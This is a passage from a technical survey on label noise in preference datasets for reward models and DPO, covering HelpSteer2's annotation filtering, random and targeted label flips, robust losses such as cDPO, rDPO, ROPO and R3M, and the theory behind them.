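UltraFeedback collected only one overall score for each response. HelpSteer2-Preference had three to five people judge each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. It kept the three judgments closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise used their rounded average.

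The limit on the spread removes the example with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3. Without it, the average of −1, 2 and 3, which is 1.33, would round to 1, and the dataset would record a slight preference for the second response even though the judges had split two against two.

The rule prevents a single bad judge from reversing a task's label, although the task may be dropped from training. Suppose two of a task's three judges prefer the same response and the third wrongly prefers the other. If any of the three preferences is more than slight, the spread is above two points and the rule removes the task. If all three are slight, as in 1, 1 and −1, the average rounds to 0, and the developers leave ties out of training.

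Two colluding judges can do more damage. HelpSteer2 cleaned its separate ratings of individual responses in a similar way. Suppose three honest people rate a response 1, 2 and 3, and two colluders both rate it 3. The three closest ratings are all 3, so the rule gives 3 with no spread, although the honest average is 2. Averaging all five ratings would give 2.4, which is closer to the honest average, while the median would also give 3.

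The same trick can reverse a label on the preference scale. If the honest judgments are −2, −2 and 1, two colluders who answer 1 produce three identical votes for the second response. When all three honest judges prefer the same response, two colluders can at most turn the result into a tie.

Like consensus sampling, this rule searches for a group of measurements that agree, but agreement among three people on a six-point scale is weak evidence. With five judges, at least three will prefer the same response, and three judgments on the same side of the scale span at most two points. A task with five judges therefore always passes the filter, even if they all answer at random.

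The developers' agreement figure rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when they applied the rule, and to 0.878 when they removed ties. But if every task had five judges who answered at random, keeping the closest three would still produce agreement of roughly 0.8 or more. The raw figure of 0.489 is much better evidence that the judges agreed more than they would by chance.

A better test is whether the cleaned data train a better reward model. Wang and colleagues' model scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the full rule. It scored 92.7 when they put the high-spread tasks back, and 92.3 when they also used every judgment instead of the closest three. Dropping high-spread tasks therefore seems to have helped more than discarding individual judgments. The evidence is modest. For each version, they reported the checkpoint that scored highest on RewardBench, and a difference of 0.4 points on about 3,000 comparisons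 could be due to chance.

HelpSteer3-Preference applies the same rule to a larger dataset of 40,476 comparisons, and agreement after cleaning is 0.890. It keeps ties in the public data but doesn't train on them. It also removes a task if even one judge calls both responses invalid, so one careless judge can remove a comparison on which everyone else agrees.

Such a rule would not have caught UltraFeedback's error. If GPT-4 had given the empty response an overall score of 1 three times, and the same faulty step had processed each score, all three would have become 10. Repeated judgments protect against independent mistakes by the judges but not against a mistake that affects every judgment in the same way.

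### Squared error and Bradley–Terry on cleaned data

HelpSteer2 has both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could compare squared error with Bradley–Terry losses directly. All the models below started from Llama 3.1 70B. The scaled loss multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by the preference's strength (1 to 3). The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts the strength from the reward difference inside the logistic function.

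| Training | RewardBench | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Squared error, five kinds of rating | 92.4 | 85.5 | 95.1 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Squared error, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

Extrapolating the last model's weights beyond their trained values raised its score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between squared error and Bradley–Terry matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of each preference.

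The gain in the last row probably came from the separately collected preference labels rather than from combining the two losses. When the researchers converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage instead, the score was 92.9, no better than the 93.0 they had started from.

These results don't show which loss tolerates more outliers, because the developers had already removed the most obvious ones. They tested uncleaned preferences only with the two-stage method. To compare the losses' tolerance, someone would have to train each one on the raw judgments, or on data with false scores added at known rates.

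Wang and colleagues argue that the scaled loss should be more robust to annotation errors. People rarely confuse a much better response with a much worse one, so most mistakes occur among slight preferences, which get the least weight. This is reasonable for human mistakes, but scaling would backfire with errors like UltraFeedback's, where the wrongly preferred responses often have the largest recorded score leads. If the model correctly prefers one response by 3 points, but a label wrongly says that the other is much better, the plain loss for that pair is 3.05 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The gradient is also three times as large under the scaled loss.

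### When dissent is not an error

Discarding the judgments that disagree most makes sense if they are mistakes, but they may come from people who want something different. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those its developers had filtered out. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

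The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why. In HelpSteer2, response length played a part in 44% of disagreements, formatting in 32%, factual mistakes or other defects in a response in 24%, and an ambiguous prompt in 22%. The shares overlap because a disagreement can have several causes. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. Still, most of these disagreements look like differences in taste or in how people understood the request.

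If three of five people strongly prefer a long answer and two strongly prefer a short one, their scores are 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3. The three-closest rule records a 3 with perfect agreement. It discards the two honest dissenting scores just as it would discard two malicious ones, and the fitted margin will be too large, as it was when trimming removed dissenting votes from a logistic regression.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models become overconfident about such pairs. When they trained a squared-error model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 where they held strong and opposite preferences. The problem remained when they trained on every annotator's label, with either squared error or Bradley–Terry, so the three-closest rule isn't the only cause. A model that gives each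 response a single score has no separate way to represent disagreement about it.

UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 rather than a group of people, raises a related problem. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, checked whether three automatic scorers preferred the recorded winner in 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose scorers did so in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to judge safety did so in only 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than chance. Removing every label a scorer disagreed with would therefore discard about a quarter of the data with either general-purpose scorer and more than half with the safety scorer.

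The study interprets the labels as one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. That fits how GPT-4 produced them, since safety was not one of the four aspects it rated. But 45.2% is close to what an unrelated scorer would get. Many prompts in the collection probably have little to do with safety, and the safety scorer's preferences on those may be meaningless. The result is better evidence that the labels don't reflect safety than that they favor less safe responses.

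Conflicting values can make a reward model worse even when every rater labels honestly. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together often did worse than models trained on one of them. A developer who saw only the lower accuracy might blame noisy labels and start trimming the data, but training two separate models would keep both sets of preferences.

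The false 10s in UltraFeedback are a much clearer case of error, because they contradicted GPT-4's own critiques of the same responses. A difference in values can't explain a top score next to a complaint that the response was empty. Comparing scores with the judge's written reasons can find errors like these without penalising raters who hold minority views. The same check could work on HelpSteer, whose annotators also had to justify each preference in writing.

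To handle disagreements between people, Zhang and colleagues propose keeping all the labels and having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. Their model was much better than standard reward models at telling which pairs of responses people disagreed about, improving by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It would still need accurate scores. If half of the empty responses were rated 1 and the other half 10, the model could learn that people are sharply divided about empty responses.

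## Reward models trained on randomly flipped labels

UltraFeedback's false scores probably flipped about 3% of its labels without visibly harming the trained models. Random flips can affect a far larger share of labels without changing the order of the responses. Suppose flips are the only errors, and each label is flipped with the same probability η, regardless of the prompt and responses. Then η is the corrupted fraction.

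### How flips shrink the margin

Write a label as +1 if the first response won and −1 if it lost, and let *p* be the probability that an honest annotator picks the first. Honest labels then average 2*p* − 1. Flipping a fraction η of them changes the average to

$$(1-\eta)(2p-1)-\eta(2p-1)=(1-2\eta)(2p-1).$$

Least squares fits the average label, so with unlimited data random flips multiply every fitted margin by exactly 1 − 2η, which is 0.6 at η = 0.2. In a linear reward head, they multiply all the weights by this factor, even if the true rewards aren't linear in the features, so the scores keep their order. The same holds for IPO, whose targets are ±1/(2τ) instead of ±1.

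The logistic loss fits probabilities. After the flips, the first response wins with probability

$$q=(1-\eta)p+\eta(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q-\tfrac12=(1-2\eta)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that DPO converges to *q*, the preference probability after label flips, instead of the true probability *p*. When 20% of labels are flipped (η = 0.2), a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74. The fitted margin, which is the log-odds of the preference, falls from 2.20 to 1.05 but stays positive. Stronger preferences lose a larger share of their margin, which falls from 4.60 to 1.35 for a preference of 0.99. At this flip rate, the margin can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however strong the preference is.

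Neither loss therefore breaks down in the ordinary sense below η = 1/2. The margins keep their sign below 1/2, reach zero there, and reverse above it. The losses tolerate far more flips than the leaderboard, where flipping 1% of the votes erased a 51–49 lead, because every one of those flips went against the leader. Random flips go both ways, and at η = 0.2 they only narrow the same lead to 50.6–49.4.

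The effect of the shrinkage depends on how the scores are used. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several responses, but in reinforcement learning, shrunken rewards are too weak relative to the drift penalty, as in a collapsing logistic fit, unless the developer lowers the penalty to match.

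### What the calculation assumes

With limited data, flips weaken the signal without reducing the random noise in the labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bounds the estimation error for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the fraction of labels flipped. Matching the bound for clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

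The model must also average over similar pairs instead of memorising each label. A network that memorises gives a flipped pair the wrong sign, even if most similar pairs have correct labels. Liang and colleagues' results with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, fit this explanation. On the original labels, a second pass through the data raised DPO's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the win rate fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training for a limited number of steps instead of assuming convergence. They find that the decline depends on the number of samples and the distribution of the preferences as well as the noise rate.

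Even with unlimited data, a reward model trained with the logistic loss on randomly flipped labels can misorder responses that nobody has compared directly. Suppose A is 4.4 above W in true reward, B is 2 above M, and M is 2 above W, so A is better than B by 0.4. If annotators make only those three comparisons and 20% of the labels are flipped, A's learned lead over W shrinks to 1.34. The gaps between B and M and between M and W shrink to 0.99 each, so B's lead over W is 1.97, which puts B ahead of A. Least squares on ±1 labels puts B ahead of A even on clean data, so the flips don't change its ordering.

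### Swapping up to half the labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how flipped labels affect real reward models. The study began with an experiment on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice when someone replaces their choice with the alternative. Fifty people compared AI responses, and on some trials they then saw the response they had rejected and were asked to justify choosing it. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. This suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly, but it doesn't measure how often recorded labels are wrong, because each swap came after the choice.

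For the reward-model experiment, Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. At each rate, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) as Bradley–Terry models for one pass through the data. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

Accuracy fell slowly at first, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it had fallen by 17.4 points, and DeBERTa was no better than chance. The average margin fell much faster. According to curves fitted to the results, it halved at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. As the formula for *q* predicts, DeBERTa lost its confident correct predictions without gaining confident wrong ones.

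But Gemma's figure is higher than the formula allows. If a model fits the flipped probabilities exactly, its average margin must halve by η = 25%, or by 19% if every preference probability is 0.9. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, or one training pass may have been too short for the models to reach their best fit. The curve is also uncertain between 30% and 50%, where Wu tested no rates.

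At 10% swaps, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. About 6.1% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would presumably occur between any two training runs. The linear correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.29 at 30% swaps. At 50%, where the labels contained no information about quality, the rank correlation with length was 0.39. Shrinking all the scores uniformly would leave these correlations unchanged, so the networks were not simply learning a scaled-down version of the same reward.

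Wu then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses, and scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. With 50% of the labels swapped, choosing from more responses did not improve these scores, although the corrupted model's own scores for its choices kept rising. That rise is not evidence of quality, because the maximum of a larger set of scores is higher even when the scores are meaningless.

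Other experiments also found a gradual decline. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models' performance on four datasets was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with 25% random labels and 0.757 with 50%. A random label is correct about half the time, so 50% random labels correspond to roughly 25% flips. Between 25% and 50% random labels, accuracy on safety pairs hardly changed, while accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 0.722 to 0.619.

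### Smoothing the labels and correcting the loss

*Conservative DPO*, or cDPO, applies label smoothing to DPO. Let *m* be the margin and $\hat\eta$ the flip rate that the developer assumes. The loss is

$$-(1-\hat\eta)\log\sigma(m)-\hat\eta\log\sigma(-m).$$

As in hidden logistic regression, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a finite margin, here log((1 − $\hat\eta$)/$\hat\eta$), which can limit memorisation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* found that a reward model trained on the clearest preferences quickly reached a loss near zero and learned superficial patterns, and that label smoothing improved it considerably.

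Smoothing mixes some of the opposite label into every pair, which in expectation is equivalent to a second round of flips, so it doesn't undo the first. With a true preference probability of 0.9 and η = $\hat\eta$ = 0.2, the flips reduce the margin from 2.20 to 1.05, and cDPO's smoothing reduces it further to 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues' *robust DPO*, or rDPO, subtracts the opposite label instead:

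$$\frac{-(1-\hat\eta)\log\sigma(m)+\hat\eta\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\hat\eta}.$$

When the assumed flip rate $\hat\eta$ is 0.2, the corrected loss is 4/3 of the loss for the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss for the reversed label. If the assumed flip rate is right, the corrected loss averaged over correct and flipped labels equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The same correction works for reward models and IPO.

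The table shows the margins that these losses produce with unlimited data when 20% of the labels are flipped.

| True preference | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO, assuming 20% | rDPO, assuming 10% | rDPO, assuming 20% | rDPO, assuming 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 1.39 | 2.20 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 1.88 | 4.60 | infinite |

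Underestimating the flip rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, but overestimating it can be worse. For a preference of 0.9, 26% of the labels in the flipped data are dissenting. If the developer assumes a flip rate above 26%, the correction removes more dissent than the data contain, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. For a preference of 0.99, this happens at any assumed rate above 20.6%.

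The correction also needs many similar pairs. In rDPO, the gradient on each pair's margin has DPO's usual weight plus a constant $\hat\eta/(1-2\hat\eta)$, which is 1/3 at an estimated flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%. Wrong labels get this extra weight too, and they are outweighed only because more of the similar pairs are labelled correctly. A network that memorised each pair separately could keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, including those of the flipped pairs.

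Liang and colleagues' ROPO does not require knowing η. Its main component is the loss σ(−*m*), which is close to 1 when the model confidently contradicts the label and close to 0 when it confidently matches it. The losses for a label and its reverse add up to 1, so random flips change an expected loss *L* into (1 − 2η)*L* + η, which has the same minimizer for every η below one half. However, this loss ignores the strength of a preference. Its best fit is an infinite margin for any *p* above one half, whether 0.51 or 0.99, so ROPO adds a small amount of the DPO loss. ROPO also filters out the 20% of pairs with the largest losses and generates new responses to their prompts.

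### Estimating the flip rate

A developer can't determine the flip rate from the labels alone without further assumptions, because a preference of 0.9 with 20% flips and a preference of 0.74 with none produce the same data. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, comparing settings on held-out data. But if the held-out labels contain the same flips, the ordinary loss will be lowest with no correction, since the best prediction of those labels is the preference rate with flips included. The developer therefore needs some checked labels. If flips are uniform, the simplest estimate is the error rate on pairs with an obvious right answer.

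Automatic estimates of how much data is mislabelled vary widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabelled data, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of Stanford Human Preferences.

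The last two figures are unlikely to be flip rates. At 47.8% flips, matching the accuracy of clean data would take about 500 times as many labels. The HH-RLHF estimate also covers 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the program apparently judged each response separately. That method would flag many correct labels as wrong, because whether a response won depends on the response it was compared with.

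Knowing the exact flip rate doesn't reveal which labels were flipped. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random, and annotators are known to prefer one response to another 90% of the time. Of every 100 labels on such pairs, 18 contradict the majority preference because they were flipped and 8 because the annotator disagreed with the majority, so 31% of the contradicting labels were never flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that finding every flip among *n* pairs, with one label each, requires margins of order log *n*. For 160,000 pairs, log *n* is about 12, and a margin of 12 corresponds to a preference above 99.999%.

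### Robust losses on clean and noisy labels

Liang and colleagues compared the methods using Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent, for different shares of added label flips.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| IPO | 88.5 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 |
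| ROPO, loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO, with filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

DPO's score fell by only 8 points with 40% of labels flipped. At that level, training with ROPO's loss function alone scored 3.7 points higher than DPO, while rDPO scored only 0.6 higher. Without added flips, ROPO's loss function scored 1.4 points lower than DPO, and rDPO scored 3.6 lower. These last two differences are approximate because DPO's 90.6% is Zephyr's published score, while the other results come from new training runs.

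Chowdhury and colleagues found a much larger benefit from rDPO on a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. The average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. When they trained a separate reward model instead, label smoothing did help. The final score was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction.

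cDPO does poorly in the newer comparisons. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR and HH-RLHF with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, and used GPT-5.1 to compare each method's answers with DPO's. On both datasets and at every flip rate, cDPO and IPO lost to DPO more often than they won. rDPO and Dr. DPO, which optimises for a worst case among data distributions near the observed one, won more often than they lost. All models trained for only one pass over the data, so rDPO's stronger updates may have helped simply by speeding up training.

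Qu and colleagues' own method learns a weight for each pair. It had the best overall score at every flip rate, but how well it recognised flips depended on the data. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50. The comparison included no test on unflipped data, so it doesn't show how much performance any of these methods loses when the labels are clean.

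*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compares plain DPO with two robust methods, Dr. DPO and the paper's own DPO-PRO, which penalises confident predictions on close pairs. The task was to write reward functions for a maternal-health phone programme. On clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, the order reversed, and DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. Random flips shouldn't make a method better, yet both robust methods did much better with them, so the evaluation was probably too noisy to measure precisely how much the robust methods lose on clean labels.

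Their results on UltraFeedback were closer. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, DPO had a win rate of 43.8% when trained on clean labels, and DPO-PRO had between 40.3% and 43.2%, depending on the penalty's strength. DPO also beat every version of DPO-PRO with 30% of labels flipped. DPO-PRO was ahead only at 60%, where most labels are wrong and a method can gain just by learning less from them.

Luo and colleagues' method estimates a reliability weight for each label and can reverse a label that the model's predictions strongly contradict. They report that its win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and that it exceeded the win rate of DPO trained on clean labels. Correcting the flipped labels can't by itself explain an advantage over clean training, so the method may also be correcting errors in the original labels or reducing overfitting.

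### Flips that depend on the prompt or the annotator

An average flip rate below one half keeps the better answer favored on every pair only if the rate is the same for every pair. Suppose 60% of labels are flipped on one fifth of the prompts, perhaps difficult mathematics, and 10% on the rest. The average is 20%, but on the difficult prompts a 0.9 probability that the label favors the better answer falls to 0.42. The model then learns to score the worse answer higher on those prompts, and more data with the same flip rates reinforces the error.

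One-sided errors can reverse close preferences at even lower rates. If annotators choose the longer response 20% of the time when the shorter one is better, but never make the opposite mistake, a true preference of 0.6 for the shorter response becomes 0.48. Every preference for a shorter response between 0.5 and 0.625 reverses. rDPO can't repair this because it applies the same correction in both directions.

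*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested length-dependent flips on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, flipping pairs so that the labels favoured shorter responses. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO.

Wu also compared targeted swaps, always corrupting 30% of the labels. Swapping the labels of the pairs with the largest margins left most of the reward signal intact, while swapping those of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa disagreed with the original model on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swaps, 40% after the small-margin swaps, and 20% after random swaps.

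This result is surprising because reversing labels should matter little if small margins mean that the two responses are almost equally good. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* improved a reward model by flipping the 20% of pairs with the lowest average margins. The two experiments may have selected different kinds of pairs, since a low margin can mean either a near-tie or that the model scores the rejected response much higher. Wu's result shows that 30% corruption can have very different effects depending on which labels are wrong, but it needs replication before anyone concludes that close pairs are the most vulnerable.

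Error rates are likely to be uneven in practice. *RE-PO*, which presents a method for training on unreliable labels, lists inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or hostile annotators among the causes of wrong labels. A careless annotator who sees a random sample of prompts spreads errors evenly, so the shrinkage formula still roughly applies, but one who labels all the legal questions concentrates the errors there. A single error rate for the whole dataset hides this difference, but checking a sample of labels for each annotator and each type of prompt would reveal it.

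## A separate correction term for each label: R3M

rDPO corrects every label by the same rule, so it can't repair errors that are concentrated on some prompts. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead gave every preference pair its own correction. Their method, R3M, adds an offset δ to the pair's margin *m* and assumes that most offsets are zero. The recorded label then has probability σ(*m* + δ), which is the Bradley–Terry model when δ = 0.

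Suppose a flipped label has a margin of −3. Under Bradley–Terry its probability is 0.05, so the reward model comes under pressure to change. An offset of 5 raises the probability to 0.88 and removes most of the pressure. Free offsets could explain away every label, so R3M charges for them:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\;\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big].$$

An ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes absolute values, sets many offsets to exactly zero. The offsets serve a similar purpose to the per-match weights in registration. Tibshirani (2013) had already added such offsets to logistic regression in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*.

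The paper's explanation of the offset's sign is confusing. Bukharin and colleagues define *m* from the recorded winner, but they also write that a very negative offset makes a wrong label likely. That would be true if *m* were measured from the response that is really better. With their definition, a flipped label has a negative margin, and only a positive offset can explain it. Their algorithm uses the correct sign and never produces a negative offset.

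### From offsets to a capped pull

Fix the margin and increase δ from zero. The first term falls at the rate 1 − σ(*m* + δ), and the penalty rises at the rate λ. Increasing the offset therefore pays until the two rates are equal, which happens when *m* + δ reaches

$$T=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The best offset is *T* − *m* if the margin is below *T*, and zero otherwise. A negative offset would increase both terms. Putting the best offset back into the loss gives

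$$\ell_\lambda(m)=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(m), & m\ge T,\\[2pt] -\log(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,(T-m), & m<T.\end{cases}$$

Below *T* the loss is a straight line with slope −λ, so the gradient of a label's loss with respect to its margin never exceeds λ in size. For λ = 0.2, *T* is log 4, or about 1.39.

| Margin | Offset | Ordinary loss | R3M loss | Ordinary pull | R3M pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
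| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.39 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| −3 | 4.39 | 3.05 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Training alternates between the offsets and the reward model:

1. Compute the margins of a batch of pairs.
2. Set each offset with the formula above.
3. Hold the offsets fixed and take one gradient step on the reward model.

In the third step, a pair with a positive offset has weight 1 − σ(*T*), which equals λ. The procedure is therefore ordinary training with each pair's weight capped at λ, and the program doesn't need to store any offsets. For DPO, *m* becomes the DPO margin and the threshold stays the same.

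Despite the penalty, the offsets are not always sparse. At λ = 0.2, every pair whose label has a probability below 80% under the model gets an offset. DPO training starts with all margins at zero, so at first every pair has an offset of 1.39 and a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate. If λ is above one half, *T* is negative and no pair has an offset at the start, and if λ is 1 or more, no pair ever gets one.

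### The parallel with the Huber loss

The *Huber loss*, a standard robust loss for regression, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves that least squares with an ℓ1-penalised offset for each point gives the same fit as Huber's method. R3M modifies the logistic loss in the same way, leaving it unchanged for small errors and making it linear for large ones.

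Capping a false label's pull on the estimate reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In the ten-ratings example, a Huber loss that turns linear at a distance of 1 gives an estimate of 2.11, because the false 10 pulls the estimate up with strength 1 and the nine 2s pull it down with strength 0.11 each. The estimate would be the same if the false rating were 1,000. The Huber estimate is much better than the mean of 2.8, but a truncated square returns exactly 2.

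With preference labels, a flipped label's remaining pull matters more as training succeeds, because correct labels pull less. At a margin of 3, a correct label has a pull of 0.05. A flipped label on a similar pair has about as much pull as 20 correct ones under the ordinary loss, and as about 4 under R3M with λ = 0.2. Under a redescending loss, it would have almost none.

The cap also doesn't protect against leverage points, because it limits a pair's weight but not the length of its feature difference. She and Owen note that Huber's method can't handle even moderate leverage points, and *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) concludes that in penalised regression only a loss that stops growing protects against them.

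R3M offers no extra protection against the collapse described for logistic regression. When the weights are zero, it gives every pair the same influence on the fit, just as the ordinary loss does. An attack that makes zero weights the best fit for an ordinary reward head therefore makes them a best fit for R3M too.

The cap also distorts the margins of honest labels. Suppose many people label one pair, nothing else constrains its margin, and a share *q* above one half prefers A. For λ below one half, the best margin is

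$$\log\!\left(\frac{q}{\lambda(1-q)}-1\right).$$

The table compares this with DPO, with and without 20% random flips.

| True preference | DPO, clean | DPO, 20% flips | R3M λ = 0.2, clean | R3M λ = 0.2, 20% flips | R3M λ = 0.75, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.87 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 3.78 | 2.58 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 6.20 | 2.91 | 1.42 |

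At λ = 0.2, even a preference of 0.51 gets a margin of 1.44. The cap reduces the influence of honest minority labels as well as flipped ones, so it exaggerates margins much as trimming by fit does, although here the margins stay finite. At λ = 0.75, a typical value in the language experiments, the margins are almost the same as DPO's, so any benefit must come from something this calculation leaves out, such as less memorising of individual labels.

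### The consistency theorem

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses, in which each prompt–response combination has its own reward. There are *k* such rewards and *n* preference pairs, and *s* of the pairs have a true offset other than zero. The rewards and the true offsets must stay below fixed limits. Write *d* for the true reward difference in a pair, and put hats on estimates. With high probability,

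$$\frac1n\sum_i(\hat d_i-d_i)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(\hat\delta_i-\delta_i)^2\;\le\;\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{4s+C_0k}{n}.$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant, and γ is at most 1/4 and shrinks quickly as the limits on rewards and offsets rise.

The error goes to zero only if *s*/*n* does, so the number of outliers must grow more slowly than the sample. It could grow like √*n*, for example, which could mean a thousand outliers in a million pairs. The guarantee does not cover a fixed fraction such as 5%, where the right-hand side never drops below 12.8 however much data there is, even with γ at its largest. A value of 12.8 allows a typical error of 3.6 in each reward difference. Other methods have bounds for a fixed corrupted fraction.

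If *s* is no larger than *k*, the bound shrinks at the same rate as with clean labels. Bukharin and colleagues write that the result extends to linear rewards, where the number of weights would presumably replace *k*. For a head with 4,096 weights, the limit would be 4,096 outliers, which is 2.6% of 160,000 pairs but 0.26% of 1.6 million.

The theorem also gives no evidence that the offsets help. It sets λ to 1/*n* in an objective that averages the loss over the *n* pairs but doesn't average the penalty. Multiplying the objective by *n* gives each pair's offset a penalty coefficient of 1, which is large enough to make every estimated offset zero. So the theorem, taken literally, is about an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with bounded rewards. It holds because bounded outliers that become ever rarer do little harm to any reasonable fit.

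A small average error doesn't mean that R3M has found any outliers, although Bukharin and colleagues also describe the theorem as showing that it can identify them. If all the true offsets are bounded and only a vanishing share of them differ from zero, estimating every offset as zero also makes the second sum vanish.

### Robotic control

In the first set of experiments, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper) learned to move using preferences between short stretches of behaviour. Bukharin and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could generate labels with controlled errors and measure the robots' actual performance. They compared R3M only with the ordinary logistic loss, over ten random seeds.

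| Corruption | How it produces labels | Levels | R3M ahead | λ chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Bradley–Terry, with true rewards divided by τ | τ = 1, 2, 3 | 9 of 9 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Myopic | Recent steps count for more | discount 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 9 of 9 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Irrational | Flips the pairs with the largest true reward difference in each batch | 6.25%, 12.5%, 25% | 8 of 9 | 0.1–0.9 |

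The exception was HalfCheetah with 6.25% of labels flipped. The gains were generally larger at higher noise rates, though the two methods' results overlapped across seeds in some settings.

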